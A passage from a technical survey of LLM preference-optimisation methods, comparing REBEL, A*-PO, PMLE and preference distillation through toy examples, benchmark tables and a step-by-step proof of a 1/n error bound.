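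For text, the first term is too large to give a useful bound on a short run. With 10^470 possible responses, log N is about 1,082, so three rounds with A = 1 give a first term of 38, although the toy rewards span only 2 points. Language models don't start from a uniform policy, and the same proof allows any starting policy if KL(comparator || π0) replaces log N. If the comparator is the policy that always answers a, this KL is 0.69, and the first term after three rounds is still 0.96. The theorem is more useful for showing where errors enter, since REBEL's success depends on how well each regression fits the responses that matter.

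The theorem also bounds only expected reward. A policy that always answers a has at least as high an expected reward as any comparator, but its forward KL from the reference-tilted target π* is infinite.

No reward model can represent cyclic preferences, so for these Gao and colleagues replace each reward with the probability that the response is preferred to another sampled from the current policy. A similar bound holds, but μ must then cover every policy, not just one comparator.

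### The original experiments

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia language models and reward models of the same size. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary.

| Model size | Fine-tuned start | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
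| 1.4 billion | 24.9 | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 28.2 | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 45.2 | 68.4 | – | 77.6 | 78.1 |

DPO trained on a fixed set of human preferences, while the three methods to its right used fresh responses and a reward model. REBEL beat PPO by about 3 points at the two smaller model sizes, where it also moved slightly further from the starting model (a KL of 32.6 against 29.3, and 29.0 against 27.2). At the largest size the lead is within the noise, and the PPO figure comes from another group's paper. But REBEL needed fewer computing resources, because PPO also has to train a value network that predicts the reward.

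The comparison with iterative DPO is more informative, because iterative DPO also samples pairs from the current policy and resets the reference each round, but uses only which response scored higher. REBEL beat it by 7 to 8 points, which suggests that the size of the reward difference is useful. However, the two methods ran at different temperatures, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds over a whole dataset of prompts. For each prompt they sampled five responses and kept the best and the worst. DPO trained on the same pairs as REBEL's first round.

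| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 34.0 | 8.11 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 8.13 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 8.07 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 | 8.01 |

All three are chat benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval figure is a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. After the first round, the model beat DPO on all three. After that, its Arena-Hard score fell by 4 points and its MT-Bench score fell slightly. Gao and colleagues suspected overfitting to the prompts.

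### What repeated rounds converge to

Kim and colleagues object to the method itself. Since K exact rounds give a policy proportional to π0 exp(K·r/β), they have the same effect as one round at temperature β/K. As K grows, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring response. In the toy case with β = 1:

| Rounds | a | b | c | Expected reward | Objective J | Implied chance that a beats b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
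| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.742 | 0.550 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.007 | 0.912 | 0.480 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.969 | 0.399 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.996 | 0.327 | 0.993 |

The first round reaches π* exactly. Each later round raises the expected reward but lowers the KL-regularised objective J. The preference probabilities also drift. People choose a over b 73.1% of the time, but after five rounds the probability computed from the policy's implicit reward is 99.3%. So if the goal is to reproduce the teacher's preferences, REBEL should stop after one exact round.

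If the goal is maximum reward, however, the table shows the method working, and Kim and colleagues accept that expected reward converges to its maximum. Gao and colleagues also argue for moving the reference because, when every update is anchored to π0 and the regressions are inexact, the policy can wander around π0 without steadily improving. A finite number of rounds also limits the tilt, and a developer who plans five rounds can multiply β by five to end at π*.

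Whether maximising reward is a sensible aim depends on the reward model. Suppose it wrongly gives b a score of 1.1, above a's score of 1. After one round, a is still 1.5 times as likely as b because π0 favours it. But each round applies the reward again, including the error, and from the sixth round on b is more likely than a.

The summarisation runs had some protection against this because they subtracted λ log(π_k/π0) from the reward, with λ = 0.05. Each exact round then multiplies the accumulated tilt by 1 − λ/β and adds r/β, so for λ below β the policy converges to one proportional to π0 exp(r/λ). With λ = 0.5 in the toy case, the probability of a approaches 0.919 instead of 1. But at λ = 0.05, a one-point reward difference eventually multiplies the odds by e^20, or about 485 million, so the limiting policy is still close to collapse.

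The Llama-3 run had no such penalty and used temperatures of 10^−6, 10^−4 and 10^−2 in its three rounds. At 10^−6, an exact solution would multiply the odds by 22,000 for a score difference of 0.00001. Training stopped far short of that. With β so small, the student's term in the loss is almost zero, and each gradient step favours the better response in proportion to the reward difference. The learning rate and the length of training then determine how far the policy moves, so this run is more like ordinary policy gradient than fitting a target. Its later decline on Arena-Hard could reflect overfitting, tilting the policy too far towards the reward, or both. Kim and colleagues later found that REBEL's AlpacaEval score fell after the third of five rounds, and they propose two ways to restore a fixed target.

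### Regression on the optimal advantage

The A*-PO algorithm, which estimates β log Z and so needs no pairs, keeps the reference fixed. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, first sample eight responses per prompt from π0 and estimate V(x) = β log Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) over them. They then train on one response at a time from the current policy, minimising

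{β log[π(y | x)/π0(y | x)] − [r(x, y) − V(x)]}².

The difference r − V is the optimal advantage. In the toy case, V is 0.550. The reference stays fixed, so π* has zero loss in every round and extra rounds don't compound the tilt.

The experiments used mathematics problems and scored responses with a rule that checks the final answer, not a reward model. On the MATH dataset, A*-PO solved 76.2% of test problems and REBEL 74.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but REBEL led by 67.0% to 66.2% with 3 billion parameters. A*-PO had a clearer advantage in time and memory. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it took 11.0 hours and used 77% of GPU memory, while REBEL took 14.7 hours and used 99%. REBEL, which processes two responses at once, ran out of memory on longer problems.

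A*-PO's guarantee also needs a weaker assumption about the model class. The class only has to contain π*, whereas REBEL's has to fit a new target in every round. A*-PO's guarantee also requires π0 to solve each prompt with some minimum probability, and its rate is slower. With a standard online learning method, the part of the bound that depends on the number of rounds, K, falls as K^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. This bound, too, covers only expected reward.

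In practice, Brantley and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 to estimate V and 0.001 in the regression. V then no longer equals β log Z for the β in the loss, and no policy can match all the targets with probabilities that sum to one. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, work out the resulting compromise when the responses come from an older policy. The policy is milder than the exponential tilt if V is too low and sharper if V is too high. If we replace 0.550 in the toy case with the average reward under π0, which is 0.300, their formula puts the probability of response a at 0.752 instead of 0.784. They argue that this unintended caution explains why the mismatched temperatures help. REBEL avoids the problem because V cancels within each pair.

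### Successors that move the reference again

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, apply the optimal-advantage loss to responses from an older copy of the model. This copy also serves as the reference, and in their mathematics experiments they updated it every 50 training steps. They add no penalty for moving away from the original model, because their stated aim is to maximize reward. The tilt therefore compounds, as in REBEL.

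Even so, the variety of the model's outputs did not collapse, although it did under GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to each prompt. The chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts rose for every k up to 256. Ritter and colleagues credit the infrequent updates and the KL penalty toward the copy. The type of reward probably also helps. When every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong one 0, compounding removes the wrong answers but leaves the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. A reward model gives almost every response a different score, so compounding concentrates probability on a single response.

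On coding problems, the method matched a GRPO-trained model while using about 200,000 sampled responses, compared with 650,000 for GRPO. *KARL* (2026) uses the method to train large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, and regenerates the dataset from each new reference model.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, treats REBEL as one case of a wider family of regressions. The average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance. When both responses are drawn independently from π_k, REBEL's average loss for a prompt is therefore twice the variance of r − β log(π/π_k). That variance is also the mean squared error left after fitting the best constant for that prompt. Zhang applies the same idea to single tokens, where the constant is a KL divergence that can be computed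 from the two models' next-token probabilities. Training then needs only one response per prompt, with no value network and no separate estimate of V.

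## Preference distillation: matching probabilities instead of reward differences

A squared loss penalises an error of 4 in a reward difference equally wherever it occurs, but the effect of that error on the probability of people's choices varies widely. If a reward difference rises from 0 to 4, the probability that people prefer the first response rises from 50% to 98.2%. A further rise to 8 only takes it to 99.97%. Preference distillation measures the student's error on these probabilities instead. Yun, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025), which they later revised under the title *Beyond RLHF*. Their derivation also removes the reference policy from the preference model, so training aims at a different policy.

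### A preference model without a reference policy

Yun and colleagues assume that there is an ideal language model, which they write as π*, and that people's choices depend on the probabilities it gives to responses:

P(a ≻ b | x) = π*(a | x)^γ / [π*(a | x)^γ + π*(b | x)^γ] = σ(γ log[π*(a | x)/π*(b | x)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with γ log π*(y | x) as the score. The exponent γ > 0 sets how strongly choices reflect the probabilities. If the ideal model produces response a four times as often as response b, people choose a over b 80% of the time at γ = 1 and 67% of the time at γ = 0.5.

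Read in the other direction, the formula turns a reward model into a target policy. If r equals γ log π* up to a constant for each prompt, then π* is proportional to exp(r/γ). This is the reference-free target, and it differs from the reference-tilted target even when the rewards are the same:

| Response | Reward | π0 | Reference-tilted, β = 1 | Reference-free, γ = 2 | Reference-free, γ = 1 | Reference-free, γ = 0.5 |
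|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.500 | 0.784 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| b | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| c | −1 | 0.200 | 0.042 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At γ = 1, response c is more than twice as probable as it is under the reference-tilted target, because its low probability under π0 no longer has any effect.

### Preference maximum likelihood

The simplest way to estimate π* is to choose the policy under which the recorded preferences are most likely. For one labelled pair, this gives the loss

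PMLE loss(π) = −log σ(γ log[π(winner | x)/π(loser | x)]).

The preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE) loss is the DPO loss without its two π0 terms. An earlier paper, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), obtained the γ = 1 case by using a language model's log-probability as the reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same likelihood from an expected KL divergence between true and predicted preferences.

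In practice Yun and colleagues add a penalty, λ · KL(π || π0), to keep the policy near the reference. They argue that it avoids DPO's degenerate solutions, but it does so only partly. Suppose the data consist of a single label preferring a to b, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.1. The best policy then gives a a probability of 0.714, c a probability of 0.286 and b a probability of about four in ten million. The penalty stops probability from moving to c, since a and c keep their original ratio of 5 to 2. But b still almost vanishes, because reverse KL penalizes dropping a response only lightly. Removing b altogether gives a KL of only 0.357. The penalty that Fisch and colleagues use, KL(π0 || π), would be infinite in that case.

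### From sampled labels to probabilities

PMLE can also train on artificial labels, which make a the winner with the teacher's probability

p = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

But random labels add noise. In the toy case, p is 0.731. Even when the student already matches this probability exactly, the gradient of the loss with respect to its log-odds is −0.269 whenever a wins the draw and 0.731 whenever b wins. These gradients average to zero over many draws, but single steps keep moving the student away from the correct probability.

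Yun and colleagues replace the random label with its expected value. Let q = σ(γ log[π(a | x)/π(b | x)]) be the student's probability that a beats b. The average of the PMLE loss over the teacher's labels is

preference distillation loss(π) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Subtracting the smallest value this can take for a given p, which doesn't depend on the student, leaves

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

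This is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions (distributions over two outcomes), with the teacher's first. It is a forward KL, but because there are only two outcomes, we can compute it without sampling from the target.

In the toy case with γ = 1, the reference policy gives q = 0.625 for a against b, and the divergence is 0.025. The divergence reaches zero when a is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as b, whereas the reference-tilted target requires a ratio of 4.53.

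### The training loop

Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from a distribution μ.
2. Score both with the reward model and compute the teacher's probability p.
3. Compute the student's probability q from its log-probabilities for the two responses.
4. Take a gradient step on the Bernoulli KL plus λ · KL(π || π0).

The prompts and responses can come from the reward model's training data or elsewhere. Kim and colleagues describe the method as off-policy, which matches the setting of its error bound, but in the experiments μ was the student's current policy.

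The penalty in the last step pulls the result away from the reference-free target. In the toy case with γ = 1, λ = 0.05 and pairs drawn from π0, the best policy has probabilities of about 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, slightly closer to the reference than the target's 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

### How the two losses weigh errors

The teacher's log-odds are t = r(x, a) − r(x, b), and the student's are s = γ log[π(a | x)/π(b | x)]. The gradient of the Bernoulli KL with respect to s is σ(s) − σ(t), and the gradient of the squared loss (s − t)² is 2(s − t).

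| Teacher's t | Student's s | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Gradient of Bernoulli KL | Gradient of squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | −0.231 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | −0.018 | −8 |
| 8 | −4 | 0.9997 | 0.018 | −0.982 | −24 |

The learning rate can absorb a constant factor, so only the relative sizes of the gradients across pairs matter. The gradient for the pair at t = 8 and s = 4 is four times as large as the gradient for the pair at t = 1 and s = 0 under the squared loss, but only 1/13 as large under the Bernoulli KL.

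For small errors, the Bernoulli KL is approximately a squared loss with a weight for each pair, ½ · p(1 − p) · (s − t)². When the two responses are about equally good, this is about (s − t)²/8. At t = 8, the weight is about 750 times smaller.

Small weights on lopsided pairs are useful when the teacher's large reward differences are unreliable, as they often are. In 100 comparisons, the worse response wins about twice on average if the true difference is 4 and almost never if it is 8, so a modest amount of data hardly distinguishes the two. Overtraining the reward model can widen these differences further. The gradient of the Bernoulli KL also lies between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of any one badly scored response.

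The squared loss is better when rare bad responses matter. At γ = 1, a student with s = 4 produces b once for every 55 times it produces a, while the teacher's target is once for every 2,981. This gap matters if b contains dangerous instructions, but the Bernoulli KL provides almost no gradient to close it. A proof in *iREPO* (2024) uses the fact that two preference probabilities differ by at most a quarter of the difference in their log-odds. A small error in log-odds therefore guarantees a small error in probability, but two policies with nearly equal preference probabilities can still have very different odds of producing a bad response.

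### Is the squared loss unjustified?

Yun and colleagues have a good case against the squared loss for win-or-lose labels, because the logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels and the squared loss is not. The argument extends to soft labels if the teacher's errors resemble sampling error. An estimate of the log-odds for a single pair from m comparisons has a variance of about 1/[m · p(1 − p)]. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance, as is standard, gives the factor p(1 − p) that appears in the Bernoulli KL. However, a reward model shares its parameters across all pairs, so its errors need not follow this pattern.

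The objection is weaker for a student that can match the teacher on every pair, because both losses then have the same solutions. Yun and colleagues' error bound for preference distillation covers this case. Their proof uses the distillation loss only to show that student and teacher agree on every training pair, so a squared loss without π0 would give the same bound.

Other papers also derive the squared loss from different principles. *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching* (Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda) obtains REBEL's loss by matching ratios of probabilities. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that on fresh responses from the current policy, a squared loss that keeps π0 has the same gradient as RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the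 others. This shared gradient justifies the squared loss as a way to optimise KL-regularised reward, though not as a way to estimate preferences.

Sun and colleagues also compared the two losses. Their KL version is the preference distillation loss with the implicit reward β log(π/π0) in place of γ log π. NVIDIA used it earlier to train its Nemotron-4 340B model. Sun and colleagues started from Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used a 340-billion-parameter reward model as both teacher and judge, so the teacher was correct by definition. In a separate test, the teacher was a reward model trained on preferences labelled by the judge. The table gives win rates against the starting model on 1,024 held-out prompts, with 95% confidence intervals over three runs for the smaller model. The larger model had one run per setting.

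| Setting | Bernoulli or categorical KL (%) | Squared loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, offline | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 63.3 ± 1.3 |
| 8 billion, on-policy | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 0.5 |
| 70 billion, offline | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| 70 billion, on-policy | 85.7 | 78.5 |
| 8 billion, on-policy, learned teacher | 57.3 ± 1.6 | 57.3 ± 1.2 |
| 70 billion, on-policy, learned teacher | 52.9 | 52.6 |

The offline runs used two responses per prompt, and the on-policy runs used four. With four responses, the categorical KL compares the teacher's and the student's probability distributions over all four.

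The KL loss clearly outperformed the squared loss in three of the four settings with a perfect teacher, and the two tied when the teacher was learned. The sampling-error argument implies the reverse, since down-weighting unreliable differences should help most when the teacher makes mistakes. A more likely explanation is that bounded gradients make optimisation easier. Sun and colleagues report that on-policy training with the squared loss broke down partway through, while the KL loss stayed stable in all their runs. The learned-teacher test is weak, though, because both students learned to exploit the teacher's errors and barely improved on the starting model.

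The same experiments give less support to soft labels themselves. DPO, trained offline on the same pairs using only winner and loser labels, reached 70.5% with the smaller model and 81.7% with the larger, slightly higher than training with the KL loss in both cases.

### Do people's choices reveal a model's probabilities?

The preference model of Yun and colleagues is hard to test because it fits any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model fits. Given any rewards and any γ, the policy proportional to exp(r/γ) reproduces the preferences exactly. All three reference-free targets in the toy table imply that people choose a over b 73.1% of the time, and so does the reference-tilted target when its own preference formula includes π0. Choices alone therefore can't determine γ, which developers set by hand, or whether π0 belongs in the model. The substantive assumption is that one particular policy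 is more desirable than the others that fit the preferences.

The formula has some support in psychology. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that with γ = 1 it is the Luce choice rule, a standard model of decisions in which people choose between two outcomes in proportion to an implicit distribution over all outcomes. Cognitive scientists have used this rule to sample from these implicit distributions by letting people's choices steer a sampling algorithm.

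Yun and colleagues defend the assumption mainly by criticising the usual objective. If β stays fixed, the policy remains tied to π0 however much preference data is collected, and if β shrinks toward zero, the policy collapses. They argue for specifying the distribution to be learned and how preferences depend on it, so that more data brings the estimate closer to a fixed, non-degenerate target. This is a good reason to specify a target, but the reference-tilted target is also fixed and non-degenerate, and remaining tied to π0 is a fault only if the ideal model doesn't depend on π0.

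A more serious difficulty is that this model predicts people will dislike long answers, because the probability of a text is a product of per-token probabilities and so shrinks with length. Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. An annotator simulated from the model's probabilities preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time, although the model would almost never write a short one. Using the average log-probability per token instead reduced the figure to 5%.

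A smaller γ weakens the effect. Suppose the ideal model gives each token of a good answer a probability of about 1/20. If two answers are equal except that one is 20 tokens shorter, people should choose the shorter one 99.75% of the time at γ = 0.1 and 65% of the time at γ = 0.01.

The number of possible texts causes a related problem. Of the roughly 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, perhaps 10^130 are sensible, assuming about 20 reasonable choices for each token. If a reward model scores sensible text 10 points above random tokens, then at γ = 0.1 each sensible string is 10^43 times as likely as each random one. But there are about 10^340 times as many random strings, so the target would almost always produce random text. At γ = 0.01 sensible text would dominate, but a one-point difference between two good answers would multiply their odds by 10^43, and the target would be close to collapse.

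A correct reward for the ideal model would have to put random strings hundreds or thousands of γ-sized units below good answers. Reward models' training data contains few such strings, so nothing ensures that the models learn this. In practice, the student starts from π0 and the KL penalty keeps it nearby, so its text stays sensible even if the formal target is not. Keeping π0 in the preference model addresses both problems more directly, because long texts and random strings have low probabilities under both policies, and taking the ratio of these probabilities largely removes the effect. Dumoulin and colleagues interpret DPO's formula this way, as a model of annotators who judge how much a response improves on the fluency of the base model.

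They also examined what happens when annotators disagree. In one simulation, one annotator likes iced coffee, another likes hot coffee, and the data don't record who made each choice. The fitted model serves lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. When they repeated this with a language model, where some annotators preferred short sentences and others preferred long ones, the trained model produced many sentences of medium length. Any method that fits a single score to a mixed population has this problem, but it is particularly awkward for an approach that treats the fitted distribution as the ideal one.

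### Results on summaries

Yun and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' test on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Method | Win rate, 2.8 billion (%) | KL from π0 | Win rate, 6.9 billion (%) | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 ± 1.0 | 64.4 | 55.6 ± 0.5 | 54.5 |
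| PMLE | 49.1 ± 1.4 | 31.4 | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 24.2 |
| REBEL | 71.0 ± 1.3 | 25.7 | 82.5 ± 0.9 | 29.8 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 28.4 | 83.9 ± 0.6 | 29.1 |

REBEL and preference distillation scored fresh responses with a reward model, while DPO and PMLE learned from fixed human labels. The first two methods did better by more than 20 points, a gap far larger than any difference between loss functions. They also took much longer, at about two and a half days each on four A100 GPUs, compared with three hours for DPO and six for PMLE.

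Preference distillation beat REBEL by 2.8 points at the smaller size and 1.4 at the larger. These gaps are 2.5 and 2.2 standard errors, assuming independent seeds, but with only three seeds per method they are suggestive, not conclusive.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the target and the temperature changed with it. REBEL used a temperature of 1 and a moving reference, whereas preference distillation used a temperature of γ = 0.1 and no reference in its preference model. A one-point reward difference therefore corresponds to a factor of e in the odds for each round of REBEL and e^10 for preference distillation. Both methods used a KL penalty with weight 0.05.

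The comparison in which PMLE beats DPO has similar problems. Yun and colleagues attribute PMLE's much lower KL to its KL penalty, which they estimated on fresh responses. But the penalty's weight was only 0.00001, so a KL of 31 adds about 0.0003 to the loss. PMLE also used a third of DPO's learning rate and batches eight times as large, which may account for much of the difference.

### Results on general chat

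In the second experiment, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the teacher. They report no measure of spread for these results.

| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.10 | 29.6 | 28.7 | 26.8 |
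| DPO | 8.32 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| PMLE | 8.30 | 53.2 | 50.4 | 46.5 |
| REBEL | 8.17 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Preference distillation | 8.18 | 54.5 | 46.9 | 41.9 |

Preference distillation again beat REBEL on every measure, though by only 0.01 on MT-Bench. But it beat PMLE only on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, by 1.3 points, and trailed PMLE by 4.6 points on Arena-Hard. DPO also outscored both reward-model methods on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The Bernoulli loss can't be the cause of these lower scores, since REBEL did worse still. A more likely cause is something the two methods share, such as the reward model or the way responses were collected.

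The settings again complicate the comparison. REBEL ran at a temperature of 10^−6, as in the first round of Gao and colleagues' Llama-3 run, so it was again closer to policy gradient than to regression. PMLE, the best method on Arena-Hard, used a γ of 0.005 and omitted the KL penalty that was meant to protect it from DPO's degeneracy. For preference distillation, Yun and colleagues reused the γ from the summary experiments because a new search would have been expensive, and they suggest its results may therefore be conservative.

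In both experiments, preference distillation included a KL penalty and trained on responses from a policy that changed with every step. The method's error bound instead applies to the exact minimiser of the loss without a penalty, on a fixed sample of independent pairs.

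## Why preference distillation's error falls as 1/n

A student trained by preference distillation can differ from the ideal model π* because the teacher learned from a limited number of noisy human choices and because the student matched the teacher only on the pairs it was trained on. Theorem 6 of *Beyond RLHF* covers both errors with a single bound on the expected forward KL, KL(π* || student). The bound is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of preference pairs.

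### What the theorem assumes

For each prompt x, two responses a and b are drawn independently from a sampling policy μ, and a person prefers a to b with probability p* = σ(γ log[π*(a | x)/π*(b | x)]). Developers use maximum likelihood to fit a reward function r from a class ℛ to n such labelled pairs. This reward function defines a teacher policy π̃ proportional to exp(r/γ). The student π̂ is the policy in a class Π with the lowest distillation loss on the same pairs, without a KL penalty.

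The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Π is finite and contains π* (realisability).
2. For every policy in Π, log π(y | x) stays within a distance B of its average over responses from μ.
3. The coverage coefficient C, defined below, is finite.
4. For every reward function r in ℛ, Π contains the policy proportional to exp(r/γ), so the student can imitate any possible teacher.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data,

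average over prompts of KL(π* || π̂) ≤ constant · (C/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and, for γ up to 1, the constant depends only on B.

The proof also requires ℛ to contain the true reward, γ log π*, up to a function of the prompt, although the theorem does not list this assumption. If every reward in ℛ gave b and c the same score, the reward model could not learn that people prefer b to c from any amount of data.

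To define C, let Δ(y) be the error in a policy's log-probability, log[π(y | x)/π*(y | x)], minus the average of that error over responses from μ. C is the smallest number such that, for every policy in Π,

average of Δ² over responses from π* ≤ C · average of Δ² over responses from μ.

C is at most the largest ratio of π* to μ, which is the cruder kind of coefficient in REBEL's guarantee. In the toy case with γ = 1, π* gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If μ is the reference policy, the largest ratio is 0.665/0.5, for a, so C is at most 1.33.

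C can be finite even when that ratio is infinite. Suppose μ produces b and c half the time each and never produces a. If the policies in Π can set the probability of a freely, the data contain no information about it and C is infinite. But if every policy comes from a reward that assigns w, 0 and −w to a, b and c, comparing b with c determines w, and therefore the probability of a. An error of 1 in w then makes Δ equal to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The average of Δ² is 1.58 under π* and 0.25 under μ, so C is 1.58/0.25, or about 6.3.

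*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses the same kind of condition. Offline methods need one. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the data cover only part of the response space, an IPO policy can have the lowest possible error on the data distribution and still have a KL-regularised objective J of minus infinity.

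### Step 1: the teacher's error

Consider one candidate reward function, which predicts that people will prefer a with probability p. Divide the likelihood of the observed labels under this candidate by their likelihood under the true preferences, and call the square root of the result L. For a single pair, the average of L over the random label is

√(p · p*) + √((1 − p)(1 − p*)).

This equals 1 if p = p* and is smaller otherwise. The difference from 1 is the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions. Let H be the average of this squared distance over pairs from μ. Because the pairs are independent, the average of L over datasets of n pairs is (1 − H)^n, which is at most e^(−nH).

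By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Setting k = |ℛ|/δ and adding up the probabilities for all |ℛ| candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate has

L ≤ (|ℛ|/δ) · e^(−nH).

The teacher has the highest likelihood in a class that includes the truth, so its L is at least 1. Its H is therefore at most log(|ℛ|/δ)/n. The squared difference between two probabilities is at most four times their squared Hellinger distance, so the teacher's probability p̃ satisfies

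average of (p̃ − p*)² ≤ 4 log(|ℛ|/δ)/n.

Yun and colleagues take this argument from Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*.

Suppose, for example, that the data compare only a with b, and that 1,000 candidates all predict 0.5 when the true probability is 0.731. Each comparison multiplies the average of L by 0.971, so after 340 comparisons the average is 1/20,000. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates fits the labels as well as the truth does is therefore at most 5%.

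The bound applies to a squared error, which falls as 1/n because the error itself falls as 1/√n, like the error in estimating a coin's bias from n tosses. The final KL bound can fall as 1/n only if the remaining steps keep the error squared.

### Step 2: the student's disagreement with the teacher

By the fourth assumption, Π contains a policy identical to the teacher. Its distillation loss is zero after we subtract the constant that no student can avoid. The student minimises this loss, so its loss is also zero and it reproduces the teacher's preference probability on all n training pairs. It may still disagree with the teacher on other pairs.

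To limit that disagreement, take any possible teacher and any possible student whose preference probabilities differ by more than ε on average. A difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, so the two must differ on more than a fraction ε of pairs. The chance that they agree on all n training pairs is then at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |Π|² combinations of teacher and student, so the chance that any such combination agrees on every pair is at most |Π|² e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

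average of |p̂ − p̃| ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where p̂ is the student's preference probability. We have to consider every combination because the teacher learned from the same pairs and so depends on them.

With a million policies, 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the student's probability differs from the teacher's by at most 0.0034 on average. The average squared difference is no larger, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 can't increase it. The average difference itself, not just the average squared difference, falls as 1/n because the teacher's probabilities contain no label noise.

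The square of a sum of two errors is at most twice the sum of their squares. If we allow each of the two bounds a failure probability of δ/2, they combine to give

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ [4 log(2|Π|/δ) + 8 log(2|ℛ|/δ)]/n.

### Step 3: from probabilities to log-ratios

A small error in a preference probability can correspond to a larger error in the log-odds. An error of 0.01 in the probability means an error of 0.04 in the log-odds when the probability is near 0.5, and about 0.5 when it is near 0.98.

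The boundedness assumption limits this effect. The slope of the logistic function at log-odds z is at least ¼e^(−|z|), and no policy in Π has log-odds beyond ±2γB. For the student's error Δ, this gives

|p̂ − p*| ≥ ¼ e^(−2γB) · γ |Δ(a) − Δ(b)|.

Now square both sides and average over pairs. Since a and b are independent draws from μ, and Δ averages zero under μ, the average of [Δ(a) − Δ(b)]² is twice the average of Δ². Therefore

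average of Δ² over μ ≤ (8e^(4γB)/γ²) · average of (p̂ − p*)².

The factor 1/γ² arises because each choice carries less information about the policy's probabilities when γ is small. The summary experiments use γ = 0.1, which makes the factor 100. At that value, if the ideal model gives one response four times as often as another, people choose the more frequent response only 53% of the time.

### Step 4: from the sampled responses to the target's

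The bound so far is on the average of Δ² over responses from μ, but the forward KL averages over responses from π*. Switching from μ to π* multiplies the bound by at most C, by the definition of coverage.

### Step 5: why the KL divergence is quadratic

Let u(y) = π̂(y | x)/π*(y | x). The forward KL is the average of −log u over responses from π*. The average of u itself under π* is the sum of the student's probabilities, which is 1, so adding u − 1 does not change the average:

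KL(π* || π̂) = average over π* of (u − 1 − log u).

Schulman (2020) used this identity in *Approximating KL Divergence* to estimate KL from samples. For two normal distributions with a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for −log u and 1.42 times for u − 1 − log u. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that the added term, u − 1, is a control variate, a quantity with zero mean that usually reduces the variance of an estimate.

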